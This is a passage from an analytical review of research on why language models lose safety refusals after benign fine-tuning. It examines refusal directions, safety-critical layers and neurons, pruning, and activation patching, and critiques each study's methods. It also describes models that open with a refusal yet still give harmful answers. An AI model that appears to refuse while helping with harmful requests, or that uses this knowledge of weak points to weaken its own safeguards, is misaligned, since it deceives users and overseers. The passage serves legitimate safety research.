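Du and colleagues averaged their rates over six test sets, four of which disguise the requests. On AdvBench, one of the two with plain requests, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-2's average harmfulness score from 1.03 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. The score was 1.14 with the penalty and 1.12 when they instead mixed 1,000 safety examples into the training data. Safety data therefore did about as much as the penalty for plain requests, and combining the two helped mainly with disguised ones.

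In the table, the penalized models from Du and colleagues received a strong penalty early in training and none afterwards. This worked better than a mild penalty throughout, which left Llama-3 refusing only 37.3% of the requests. The difference suggests that much of the damage happens early and that later training doesn't necessarily repeat it. However, the schedule with the strong early penalty also requires longer training, so the timing of the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

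A method can also preserve refusals without using the refusal direction. SWAT, a rival method that Du and colleagues tested, shifts more of the learning onto modules that can change without much loss of safety. Llama-3 refused 68.6% of the requests with SWAT, more than with the early penalty, but SWAT did worse than the penalty on the other two models. SWAT may reduce drift as a side effect, so this result doesn't rule out drift as a cause.

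### Refusals that contain harmful answers

On GSM8K, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri compared LoRA without a penalty to their activation edits with one, so any difference in results could come from either the fine-tuning method or the penalty. They varied only the penalty in the Llama experiment that tracked drift over 1,000 steps. The attack success rate reached 41% without the penalty, 12% with a moderate one and 7% with the strongest. Their measure of usefulness fell from 0.781 without the penalty to 0.772 with the moderate one and 0.749 with the strongest. This experiment isolates the effect of the penalty, but apparently after harmful rather than benign fine-tuning.

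The other problem concerns what counts as a refusal. After penalized training on GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B refused 95% of the AdvBench requests, yet 28% of its responses received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating. At least

$$0.95 + 0.28 - 1 = 0.23$$

or 23% of the responses must therefore count as both refusals and severely harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, the minimum is about 20%. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri define a refusal by its style, so one possibility is that these responses open with an apology and then help anyway.

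The penalty's benefit is smaller when measured by severe harm. The share of Gemma's responses rated severely harmful fell from 48% without the penalty to 28% with it, and Llama's fell from 42% to 24%. The penalty may preserve the opening of a refusal better than the decision to refuse, which would fit the evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens.

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found similar refusal rates after training Llama on medical questions and on general instructions, so the loss of refusals doesn't seem to be specific to mathematics. Across three benchmarks, the model refused between 60.5% and 67% of the requests without the penalty and about 95% with it.

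They also scored each response for awareness that the request was harmful. After unpenalized training on GSM8K, Llama averaged about 0.93 out of 1 on this score, although it refused only 61 to 66% of the requests. Many of the responses that did not refuse must therefore have shown some awareness of harm.

### What the penalties prove

If penalizing movement along the direction preserves refusals, that movement is probably part of the cause. This is consistent with both explanations. Fine-tuning may damage the link between recognizing harm and refusing by turning the harm signal away from the direction that later layers respond to, or it may override refusal by shifting the model's representations of all prompts toward answering. The penalty counteracts both kinds of movement, as well as shrinking, so its success can't show which of them it prevented.

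Zhu and colleagues provide a better clue in their analysis of what the penalized models wrote. Without the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote a chain of thought for 60% of the harmful requests. Of those responses, 39% were harmful, compared with 4% of the responses without a chain of thought. With the penalty, the model wrote a chain of thought for 18% of the requests, and 42% of those responses were harmful. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the model writing a chain of thought less often, since responses that contained one were about as likely to be harmful as before.

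The penalty seems to have prevented an override, since it kept a new habit from spreading to harmful requests. But the causation could run the other way. A model that is about to refuse may skip the chain of thought, so the preserved refusals may have made chains of thought rarer.

The 3-billion-parameter model changed in the opposite way. With the penalty, it wrote a chain of thought for every harmful request, up from 46% without it, but the share of those responses that were harmful fell from 42% to 10%. The penalty thus preserved refusals in different ways in two models from the same family.

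Reducing movement didn't always preserve refusals, either. Zhu and colleagues first penalized movement in layers 20 to 26 of the smaller model. The average displacement in those layers stayed near zero, but the deeper layers moved about as much as they had without the penalty, and the rate of harmful answers only fell from 20.3% to 18.7%. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 brought the rate down to 10.0%.

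In the larger model, extending the penalty from layers 15–19 to layers 15–23 raised the harmful-answer rate from 11.3% to 19.3%, even though the average displacement was close to zero throughout the penalized layers. Activations in the next layer, which had no penalty, moved more than twice as far as before. Fine-tuning seems to have fit the new data in another way. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusals depend simply on how far the activations move along one direction.

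### Harm and refusal as separate directions

Part of the difficulty is that "the refusal direction" can mean several things. The original formula compares harmful prompts with harmless ones. In a chat model that refuses nearly all harmful prompts, this is almost the same as comparing refused prompts with answered ones. After fine-tuning, the model answers many harmful prompts, so the two comparisons no longer group the prompts in nearly the same way.

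There is good evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately. Yong and Bach found that their perceived-harmfulness and compliance directions were nearly perpendicular. Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training two sets of classifiers on activations at the end of the prompt. One set distinguished 300 harmful prompts from 300 harmless ones. The other used only the harmful prompts and predicted which ones the model would refuse. They trained both sets from scratch on the original models and again on the fine-tuned ones.

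The harm classifiers were about 98% accurate before and after fine-tuning. The refusal classifiers were slightly better than chance in the original models, but after fine-tuning they were no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome.

If the two signals are separate, weakening the refusal signal can also lower the cosine, even if neither signal's direction changes. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts originally differ by 1 along a harm direction and by 1 along a perpendicular refusal direction, so that the measured direction is (1, 1). If fine-tuning leaves the harm signal alone and cuts the refusal signal to 0.2, the new measured direction is (1, 0.2), and the cosine between the two is about 0.83. A researcher would report drift, although the only change was that the model lost most of its refusal signal. Some of the drift that Du and colleagues measured could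 have this cause, because they extracted the direction by comparing harmful and harmless prompts.

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, cite several recent studies that trace refusal to multiple features in activation space. If so, keeping one direction fixed leaves the others free to change, which could be one reason the penalty sometimes failed.

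### Extracting the direction again

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to extract the direction again from the fine-tuned model and check whether it still separates harmful from harmless prompts that weren't used to compute it. They should also add increasing amounts of it to the model's activations and compare how quickly refusals rise in the fine-tuned and original models.

Poor separation would mean the model has forgotten how to recognize harm. If the prompts separate well, a slower rise than in the original model would suggest a damaged link. An equally fast rise from a lower starting point would suggest override.

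Adding the old direction to the fine-tuned model would also be useful. If the new direction produces refusals and the old one no longer does, fine-tuning has changed the refusal direction but has not removed the refusal mechanism.

Zhu and colleagues in effect ran a version of the first test when they retrained their classifiers, and the fine-tuned models passed. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so differences in style may have made them easier to separate, but a model that could no longer recognize harm should not score 98%.

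The failure of the refusal classifiers is harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models recognize harm but no longer act on it. That overstates the change in behavior, since these models still refused about 80% and 75% of the harmful requests. The classifiers also had only a small lead over guessing before fine-tuning. In the original 3-billion-parameter model, the first layer to beat the guessing rate scored 92.3% against 91.7%, a difference of about two prompts in 300.

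Another explanation is that the chain of thought determines whether the model refuses. In that case, a classifier that reads only the prompt would have nothing to detect. The 14-billion-parameter model fits this account. After the same kind of training, it almost never wrote a chain of thought, and it continued to refuse. The peak accuracy of its refusal classifiers rose slightly, from 95% to 97%.

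The closest evidence for the second test comes from Yong and Bach's steering experiments on s1.1-7B. The perceived-harmfulness direction they used came from the original Qwen model, and it still restored refusals in the fine-tuned model despite any drift.

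## Safety-critical layers and neurons

Catastrophic forgetting is a claim about a model's weights, while directions and classifiers describe its activations. Researchers therefore test the claim more directly by looking for the weights that refusal depends on. A layer or neuron is safety-critical if removing or altering it changes refusals more than an equal change elsewhere does.

Once researchers have found safety-critical layers or neurons, they can freeze them during fine-tuning, copy them into another model or switch them off. They can also remove the parts that the new skill depends on and check whether refusals return.

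### Finding the layers

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where a chat model begins to process harmful and harmless requests differently. They put every request into the same template, so every prompt ended with the same token, a colon. That token's vector is identical for all requests when it enters the first layer, so any later difference comes from what the layers have added.

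They collected these vectors for 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests and compared 500 random pairs at each layer. For a harmless request n, a harmful request m and a second harmless request n′, the gap at layer ℓ is

$$\text{gap}_\ell = \operatorname{avg}\big[\angle(v_\ell^{\,n}, v_\ell^{\,m}) - \angle(v_\ell^{\,n}, v_\ell^{\,n'})\big]$$

The second angle serves as a baseline, since any two requests differ somewhat. In all four chat models that Li and colleagues tested, the gap between the two angles was close to zero in the first layers, widened quickly in the middle and then leveled off. The base versions of three of these models showed no noticeable gap at any layer, and the fourth, Phi-3, has no public base version. Li and colleagues concluded that pretrained models can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and that safety training creates the layers that do.

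The first half of that conclusion is probably wrong. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of three base models and of chat models built from them. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The scores were 0.907 to 0.944 for the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models, so safety training added little. A difference in only a few of a vector's thousands of dimensions hardly changes the angle between two whole vectors, but a classifier can still find it. This could also explain why Zhou and colleagues detected harm in early layers, where the gap is near zero.

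The gap therefore more likely marks the layers where a chat model turns recognition into refusal. Li and colleagues' method for finding the edges of the block fits this reading. They multiplied the weights in a range of layers by a constant slightly above or below 1, which strengthens or weakens those layers' contribution, and counted how many of 721 harmless requests containing an alarming verb the model refused. The unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 169. It refused 237 when the weights of layers 9 to 14 were multiplied by 1.15, and 297 when the range was extended to layers 6 to 14. Adding layer 5 reduced the count to 189, so they set the lower edge at layer 6. This procedure finds the layers that most affect how readily a model refuses. Because every request was harmless, it doesn't measure how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

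The location of the safety layers also depends on the method used to find them. Li and colleagues point out that another group, which pruned layers and measured the loss of safety, found an entirely different range for Llama-2-Chat.

### Freezing the layers

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 ordinary examples from a dataset of financial questions and general conversation. In one version they trained every layer, and in the others they froze the safety layers, all the layers before them, or all the layers after them. The table shows the share of 520 AdvBench requests that each model did not refuse. Layer numbers start at 0.

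| Model | Safety layers | Before fine-tuning | All layers trained | Safety layers frozen | Earlier layers frozen | Later layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% | 59.4% | 37.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6–14 | 1.4% | 10.6% | 2.9% | 33.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 6–11 | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% | 19.4% | 19.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 34.0% | 35.1% |

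Freezing the safety layers prevented most of the loss in every model. In Llama-3, freezing the 7 safety layers helped far more than freezing the 19 later layers, so the benefit didn't come from training fewer weights. It also didn't come from failing to learn, since the models scored close to the fully trained versions on the new data and on a general knowledge test.

This is good evidence that, for this kind of data, refusals disappear because of changes in the middle layers. It is also mild evidence against the simplest form of override. With the safety layers frozen, more than half of each model's layers could still learn a stronger tendency to answer, and they mostly didn't learn one strong enough to prevent refusals. But that tendency may normally develop in the middle layers, in which case freezing them would block override as well as forgetting.

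The training data contained no long chains of thought, so reasoning training might damage different layers. The layers that matter seem to vary with the data and the length of training. Zheng and colleagues preserved refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat by freezing the bottom six layers. When Li and colleagues froze the same layers (0 to 5) in that model, it lost more refusals than when they trained every layer. Zheng and colleagues had trained for ten steps on ten examples designed to make the model obedient. Li and colleagues made three passes through 1,000 examples, which takes 750 steps at the batch size they report.

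Freezing such layers can also shift the damage to later ones, as Lee and colleagues showed with harmful training data.

### Moving weights between models

Transplanting weights between models gives a different kind of evidence. If copying certain weights from a model that refuses into one that doesn't makes the second model refuse, those weights encode at least part of the behavior.

Li and colleagues tried a small version of this by replacing the second half of the base Llama-3-8B with the second half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The answers became more detailed and coherent, but the model showed no tendency to refuse harmful requests. They also transplanted the first half, which contains the safety layers, but reported only answer quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether the safety layers can produce refusals in a base model.

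*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) uses transplants as its main experiment. The first pair of models is the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen model and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of it trained further on about 15,000 safety examples. The second pair is the base Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-trained descendant of its Instruct version. The models in the second pair also differ in general instruction training, so the first pair better isolates the effect of safety training.

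They selected requests that the safer model refused and the other answered. They then copied some of the safer model's weights into the other model and counted refusals by hand. The table gives the results for the first pair of models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Weights copied | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention modules, all layers | 8 | 2 |
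| MLP modules, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| Both kinds, first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Both kinds, second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLP modules, layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |

The MLP weights transferred far more refusals than the attention weights. This may be partly because the MLP modules in these models have several times as many weights as the attention modules. The transplant also carried over the safer model's mistaken refusals of harmless requests. Zong and colleagues chose the harmless requests in a similar way to the harmful ones, so the 33 refusals overstate how often the hybrid would refuse ordinary questions.

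They also conclude that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network, especially layers 8 to 11. They divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added blocks one at a time, each time choosing the one that produced the most refusals. Across two pairs of models and three sets of requests, layers 8 to 11 were the first block chosen in all six searches.

The six searches favored layers 8 to 11 only narrowly. In two of them, these layers tied with other blocks on refusals, and a secondary count of acceptable answers decided the order. In the other four, they led by a single refusal. On the larger set in the table, they produced 13 refusals, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23. The second half of the network also transferred more refusals than the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11.

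No small region was enough on its own. The number of refusals rose from 13 with one block to 64 with six, then fell to 61 with all seven. Zong and colleagues take such drops as evidence that blocks interact, but the models' output was partly random, so a difference of three could be chance. They also suggest that fine-tuning removes refusals so easily because refusals depend on a few places in the model. The numbers fit at least as well with the explanation that a refusal needs several blocks to work together, so damage to any one of them may prevent it.

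The first pair is limited as evidence about benign fine-tuning because RealSafe received its safety training after its reasoning training, whereas benign fine-tuning comes after safety training. The transplant therefore identifies the weights through which safety training can add refusals to a reasoning model. Reasoning training could remove refusals by changing the same weights or different ones.

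### Silencing safety-critical neurons

Yan and colleagues searched for individual neurons inside the MLP modules. They started with the harmful requests in HEx-PHI and made a second version of each, with small wording changes that ensured models would refuse it. For each pair, they recorded every neuron's highest activation over the request and the response, then listed the neurons whose activation rose most in the refused version. They kept the neurons that appeared on every list.

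They then set these neurons' activations to zero while the model ran, and compared the result with zeroing the same number of random neurons.

| Neurons set to zero | Change in harmful answers | Change in mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | +13.26 points | −18.19 points |
| Random | −2.19 points | −7.32 points |

So the neurons support refusal. The effect on mathematics was larger, which Yan and colleagues interpret as a sign that reasoning and safety depend on the same neurons. If so, learning mathematics could change neurons that support refusal.

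The rule used to select these neurons offers a simpler explanation for the accuracy loss. A neuron that ranks near the top for every pair is likely to be very active in general, and silencing very active neurons could damage almost any skill. Randomly chosen neurons are a weak comparison because most of them matter little. A stronger comparison would be neurons that are equally active but have no connection to refusal. If silencing those also lowered mathematics accuracy by about 18 points, the loss would not be evidence of anything specific to safety.

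The experiment also shows only what the neurons do at one moment. To argue that training makes reasoning and safety compete for them, Yan and colleagues needed to measure how the neurons' activations change.

### The reciprocal activation shift

They combined two changes into one number. Let a be a neuron's activation on harmful requests before fine-tuning and a′ its activation afterward, and let b and b′ be the same neuron's activations on mathematics problems. For a group of n neurons, the shrinkage on harmful requests and the growth on mathematics are

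$$\delta^{-}_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j:\,a_j > a'_j}\left|\frac{a_j - a'_j}{a'_j}\,a_j\right| \qquad \delta^{+}_{\text{math}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j:\,b'_j > b_j}\left|\frac{b'_j - b_j}{b_j}\,b'_j\right|$$

The reciprocal activation shift (RAS) is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta^{-}_{\text{safe}}\,\delta^{+}_{\text{math}}}{\delta^{-}_{\text{safe}} + \delta^{+}_{\text{math}}}$$

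RAS is a harmonic mean, so it is high only when both shrinkage and growth are high. If both are 2, RAS is 2, but if shrinkage is 2 and growth is 0.1, RAS is only about 0.19. Yan and colleagues interpret a high RAS as safety loss turning into reasoning gains.

RAS averages shrinkage over one set of neurons and growth over another, and the two sets need not overlap. A group can therefore have a high RAS when half its neurons weaken on harmful requests and the other half strengthen on mathematics, even though no single neuron has done both. The average is also sensitive to neurons that nearly switch off. An activation that falls from 2 to 1 adds 2 to the sum, while one that falls from 2 to 0.1 adds 38.

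To test whether RAS tracks the loss of refusals, they computed it at eight checkpoints during training on GSM8k and correlated it with the change in the rate of harmful answers. They did the same for several alternatives, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on the new task.

| Measure | OLMo2-1B | Qwen3-4B | Phi3.5-Mini | Mistral-7B | Average |
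|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAS, safety-critical neurons | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| RAS, random neurons | 0.68 | −0.67 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Growth on mathematics alone | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Shrinkage on harmful requests alone | 0.48 | −0.46 | 0.61 | −0.31 | 0.08 |
| Divergence in outputs | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.13 | −0.80 | 0.23 |

RAS has the highest average, but it ranks first for only one of the four models, Qwen3-4B. With eight checkpoints, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Qwen3-4B is well above that threshold, OLMo2-1B and Mistral-7B are close to it, and Phi3.5-Mini is far below it. In OLMo2-1B, random neurons did almost as well as the safety-critical ones. Its rate of harmful answers rose by only 0.29 points overall, so there was little loss of safety to predict.

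Checkpoints from a single training run are not independent. Harmful answers and activations on mathematics could both increase as training continues without one causing the other.

The two halves of RAS are more informative separately than combined. If catastrophic forgetting were the cause, the neurons' shrinkage on harmful requests should track the loss of refusals, but on average it hardly does, and in Qwen3-4B the correlation is negative. Growth on mathematics tracks the loss nearly as well as the full measure does. This fits behavioral override slightly better than catastrophic forgetting, although four models with eight checkpoints each are too little data for a firm conclusion.

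Yan and colleagues made one comparison that doesn't rely on checkpoints from the same run. They trained models on the two sets of edited solutions described earlier, one with effort-saving habits and one without. RAS was higher in all four models after training on the solutions with those habits. In Qwen3-4B, leaving the habits out reduced the shrinkage on harmful requests by about 28% and the growth on mathematics by about 43%. Most of the models also gave more harmful answers after training on the solutions with the habits, but this still doesn't show whether the higher RAS caused the harm or the reverse.

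### Copying, arithmetic and worked reasoning

If reasoning and safety compete for neurons, training that involves no reasoning should not reduce refusals. In Yan and colleagues' copying control, described earlier, harmful answers rose only when the training data contained reasoning. This fits the prediction, although the rise could also be due to the amount of learning, which the control can't separate from reasoning.

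Yan and colleagues' other datasets make the role of reasoning less clear. MATH401 contains direct calculations without worked steps, while MATH500 and GSM8k contain worked solutions. Averaged across eight models, harmful answers rose by about 1 point after training on MATH401, 1 point after MATH500 and 5 points after GSM8k, so worked solutions alone don't explain the increase. Yan and colleagues attribute the pattern to difficulty, because harder problems may draw out more of the habits they consider harmful.

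Qwen3-4B, the model with the strongest RAS correlation, doesn't follow the pattern. Its harmful answers rose most after training on direct calculations without worked reasoning, by 12.17 points, compared with 10.45 after MATH500 and 8.70 after GSM8k.

### Pruning the reasoning neurons

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* describes the opposite intervention. The researchers had found that added prompts made two R1-distilled models safer, and suspected that reasoning was masking a safety mechanism that still existed. To test this, they removed what they call reasoning neurons and measured harmful answers again.

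Their selection uses a score for each weight, calculated on a chosen dataset:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i, and the second factor measures how strongly input j is active across the dataset. A weight scores high if it is large and its input is strongly active. Although the researchers refer to neurons, the score ranks individual weights.

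They computed the scores twice, once on s1K, a set of 1,000 questions with worked solutions, and once on a safety dataset built from AdvBench. They then removed the weights in the top 40% for reasoning that were not also in the top 30% for safety:

$$S(p, q) = S_q^{\text{reasoning}} \setminus S_p^{\text{safety}}, \qquad p = 0.3,\; q = 0.4$$

Before pruning, the two models gave harmful answers to 29% to 45% of prompts on JailbreakBench and AdvBench. Pruning the reasoning weights clearly lowered these rates for both models, and the researchers describe this as a full restoration of safe behavior. Pruning a random 20% of the weights made no difference.

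This looks like the test in which removing the new skill brings refusals back, as override predicts. The random control helps because it shows that removing a fifth of the weights doesn't always make these models safer. But it may remove a different number of weights than the real intervention, which removes between 10% (if the safety list lies entirely inside the reasoning list) and 40% (if the lists don't overlap). Random weights are also less important on average than the top 40% for reasoning. A fairer control would remove as many weights as the real intervention does, but ones that matter for some other skill.

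Both benchmarks also influenced the procedure. The researchers built the safety dataset from AdvBench, so the rule protects weights that matter for that kind of request. They chose the two percentages based on how safe the pruned model was on JailbreakBench. Testing on requests that weren't used in the procedure would give a more reliable estimate of how much safer the models became.

### Refusing, or no longer reasoning

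A pruned model could give fewer harmful answers because it refuses again or because it can no longer write a long, detailed answer of any kind. The researchers don't report the pruned models' mathematics accuracy, how coherent their answers were or how often they explicitly refused.

Their judge, a version of Llama Guard, can't fill this gap because it rates answers as safe or unsafe, and a confused answer can be safe. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, Llama Guard disagreed with a check for explicit refusals on 9,653 of 91,090 responses to harmful requests. In 92% of those cases, the response contained no recognizable refusal, but Llama Guard rated it safe.

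In the pruning experiment described earlier, Orgad and colleagues reduced harmful answers by removing a tiny set of weights that helped produce them. Pruning can therefore make a model safer by weakening its ability to write harmful content, without strengthening its tendency to refuse.

Even if the pruned models do refuse, they might do so because they no longer write a chain of thought. This would still count as override, since refusal would return once the habit that overrode it was gone, but it would be a less surprising finding than a hidden safety mechanism. Qwen3 models refuse more when a user turns thinking off, and in Zhu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, nearly all of the benefit of their penalty came from fewer chains of thought. Telling these cases apart would require comparing the pruned models with unpruned ones made to answer without a chain of thought.

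SafeReAct, the repair method built from the pruned models, doesn't settle the question either, because its training targets combine the pruned model's activations with a reminder not to generate harmful content.

### What the R1-distilled models started from

The claim that pruning revives an original safety mechanism can hold only if the models once had one. Most of the evidence suggests that the R1-distilled models did not. Earlier sections described conflicting accounts of what these models started from, and Zong and colleagues add to the doubt by using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-based model as their example of an unaligned model.

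The Llama-based model is the clearer case, because none of these accounts traces it to a safety-trained model. If it started from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, its developers never gave it safety training that reasoning could mask. The Qwen-based model's origin is uncertain, because the accounts differ on whether it came from an Instruct version. Even if it did, we can't tell from the name how much safety training that version had.

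Pruning could still have revealed a real reluctance to give harmful answers, which the model may have learned from pretraining or from the R1 outputs used in distillation. Base models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones almost as well as chat models do, and some recent base models refuse many harmful requests. The result would then mean that reasoning overrides this general reluctance. It would be little evidence about whether safety training survives benign fine-tuning, which is the question for models such as s1.1-7B.

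### Shared neurons or separate ones

Yan and colleagues conclude that refusal and reasoning share neurons and compete for them, which is close to the classic account of forgetting. The pruning study concludes that the two depend on separate parts of the model and that reasoning masks safety, which is override. These conclusions seem incompatible at first, because if refusal and reasoning share neurons, removing the parts that reasoning depends on should also damage refusal.

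Most of the conflict comes from how each group chose what to switch off. Yan and colleagues selected neurons for their connection to refusal and didn't exclude those that also support mathematics. The pruning rule instead keeps every weight that ranks high for safety, even if reasoning depends heavily on it. Each rule was therefore likely to produce the result its group expected. A model could easily contain some weights that serve both purposes and others that serve only one, which would produce both results.

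The amount of overlap would help show how much competition is possible. If the two rankings in the pruning study were unrelated, 12% of all weights (30% of 40%) would appear on both lists by chance. The real overlap is probably larger, because both scores depend on the size of a weight. This larger overlap would be only weak evidence of sharing, since a large weight may be important for nearly everything.

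Fine-tuning also doesn't necessarily overwrite shared neurons. Li and colleagues tested for overwriting more directly by freezing scattered neurons that Wei and colleagues had identified in 2024 as critical for safety. They froze as large a share of the model as in the safety-layer experiment, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct still answered 43.7% of the harmful requests after benign fine-tuning, compared with 44.4% when nothing was frozen. If fine-tuning removed refusals mainly by overwriting those neurons, freezing them should have preserved more refusals. However, these may be the wrong neurons, and even a frozen neuron behaves differently when earlier layers have changed.

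Shared neurons are plausible, but there is only weak evidence that competition for them causes the loss of refusals. A more direct experiment supports masking, but it used models that may never have had safety training to mask. OpenThinker-7B (OT-7B above) would be a much better test because it descends from the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers repaired it with SafeReAct, which uses a pruned copy of the model, but they report the effect of pruning on its own only for the two R1-distilled models.

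## Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning

Much of the evidence so far comes from R1-distilled models, which may never have had safety training to lose. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with models that certainly had it. They compared each model before and after fine-tuning it on harmless data.

They used three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the released model and two versions with the different amounts of extra safety training described earlier (Align-256 and Align-10k). They then trained all the weights on 100 to 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, with no reasoning data. At their batch size, 100 examples take 25 training steps and 5,000 take 1,250.

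The table shows their results for Alpaca, averaged over two runs. MMLU tests general knowledge with four-option questions, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Version | Harmful answers, before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU, before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.64% | 55.01% | 27.97% |
| Llama, Align-256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 66.47% | 52.46% | 30.59% |
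| Llama, Align-10k | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 63.08% | 47.20% | 27.56% |
| Qwen, released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.25% | 69.69% | 50.58% |
| Qwen, Align-256 | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 73.97% | 70.91% | 49.28% |
| Qwen, Align-10k | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 73.71% | 68.66% | 48.53% |

The released Llama model went from 6.2% to 75.4% harmful answers in 25 steps. Extra safety training gave little protection, since only the Llama Align-10k version gave fewer harmful answers after 100 examples than the released model in its family. A version of Llama with DPO safety training rose from 0% to 67.0%. With 100 Dolly examples instead of Alpaca, the six versions in the table gave between 64.5% and 79.6% harmful answers. The increase therefore doesn't depend on one dataset, one model family or one method of safety training.

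### How easily a small change disturbs refusals

To find where the change happened, Guo and colleagues first measured sharpness, which describes how fragile a behavior is. A behavior is sharp if moving the weights slightly in the worst possible direction changes its probability a lot. For N harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, the sharpness is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_i \cdot v)^2$$

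Here g is the gradient of the log-probability of refusal i with respect to the weights, and v is a direction in which the weights could move. This number is the largest eigenvalue of an estimate of the Fisher information matrix, so it is also called "Fisher sharpness".

They calculated sharpness separately for each module in each layer, using 100 harmful requests. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on SciQ, a set of science questions, and measured the sharpness of its correct answers. They then fine-tuned both models on 100 Alpaca examples. In the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the MLP's result back to the residual stream, sharpness rose 11.2 times for refusals but only 1.2 times for science answers. Because sharpness is a squared quantity, the same small step can then change the log-probability of a refusal about 3.3 times as much as before.

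Guo and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a narrow route near the output and that benign fine-tuning makes this route fragile. But sharpness doesn't track how often a model refuses. The extra safety training had reduced sharpness by a factor of about 100 in most layers, yet the Llama Align-10k version still gave harmful answers to most of the requests after fine-tuning. The released Llama model was far sharper, but it refused nearly all of them before fine-tuning.

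The rise could also be a consequence of losing refusals. Gradients are usually small when a model assigns the target text a high probability, and they grow as that probability falls. The 100 requests came from Align-10k's training data, so the model had learned to give their refusals a high probability. Fine-tuning lowered that probability, but the model kept most of its accuracy on the science questions. The figures of 11.2 and 1.2 may therefore partly measure the same change as the behavioral tests. The loss of refusals can't be the full explanation, though, because sharpness continued to fall in the middle layers.

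### The refusal signal rises, but compliance rises higher

Guo and colleagues next used the logit lens to follow refusal through the layers. At each layer ℓ, they took its scores z for the first token of the answer and compared the best in a list of refusal tokens R with the best in a list of compliance tokens C:

$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in R} z_{\ell,t} - \max_{t \in C} z_{\ell,t}$$

A positive margin m means that the refusal score is higher than the compliance score. In the Llama Align-10k version, the refusal score rose through the late layers and overtook the compliance score. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and reached a higher level, so the margin never became positive.

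Override predicts this pattern, in which both signals are present and the signal for answering is stronger. But the refusal score can be misleading on its own. Adding 5 to every token's score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. If the scores of all common opening words rise in the late layers, the refusal score will rise too, even in a model that no longer has any tendency to refuse.

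The margin avoids this problem, but a negative margin at the last layer indicates little more than that the model is about to comply. Harmless requests would be a useful control, because if the refusal score rises just as much for a request for a bread recipe, the rise isn't a response to harm. Guo and colleagues report the scores only for harmful requests.

### Copying the original model's state into the fine-tuned one

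The logit lens only observes a model, so Guo and colleagues also intervened with activation patching. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same harmful request, copied the original's residual stream at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and let the remaining layers run. They patched only the position where the answer begins. The effect of patching layer ℓ is

$$\text{Effect}(\ell) = \frac{m^{(\ell)} - m^{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m^{\text{original}} - m^{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

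where each m is the average final margin between refusal and compliance. Suppose the margin is +4 in the original model and −6 in the fine-tuned one, and patching one layer brings it to +3.69. The patch has recovered 9.69 of the 10 points, so the effect is 0.969.

Patching had this effect at the last layer, where it recovered 96.9% of the margin. Copying in the other direction, from the fine-tuned model to the original, made the original's margin negative. They conclude that the last layer's computation is the main cause of the change in behavior.

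The experiment can't support that conclusion, because a result close to 100% at the last layer is almost guaranteed. After that layer, the model only normalizes the residual stream and converts it into token scores, so copying the original model's state there copies almost everything that determines the next token, whichever layer caused the change. The remaining 3.1% presumably comes from small changes to those two final steps. In their own patching experiments, Lee and colleagues treat the last-layer result as the maximum and measure the other layers against it.

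The results for earlier layers are more informative. If patching a middle layer restores little refusal, the later layers must be turning the original model's activations into compliance. Guo and colleagues report that the effect of patching grows with depth and becomes dominant only at the last layer. This is some evidence that the later layers matter, but it is limited because the fine-tuned model's activations remained at every other position in the prompt, where later attention modules could still read them.

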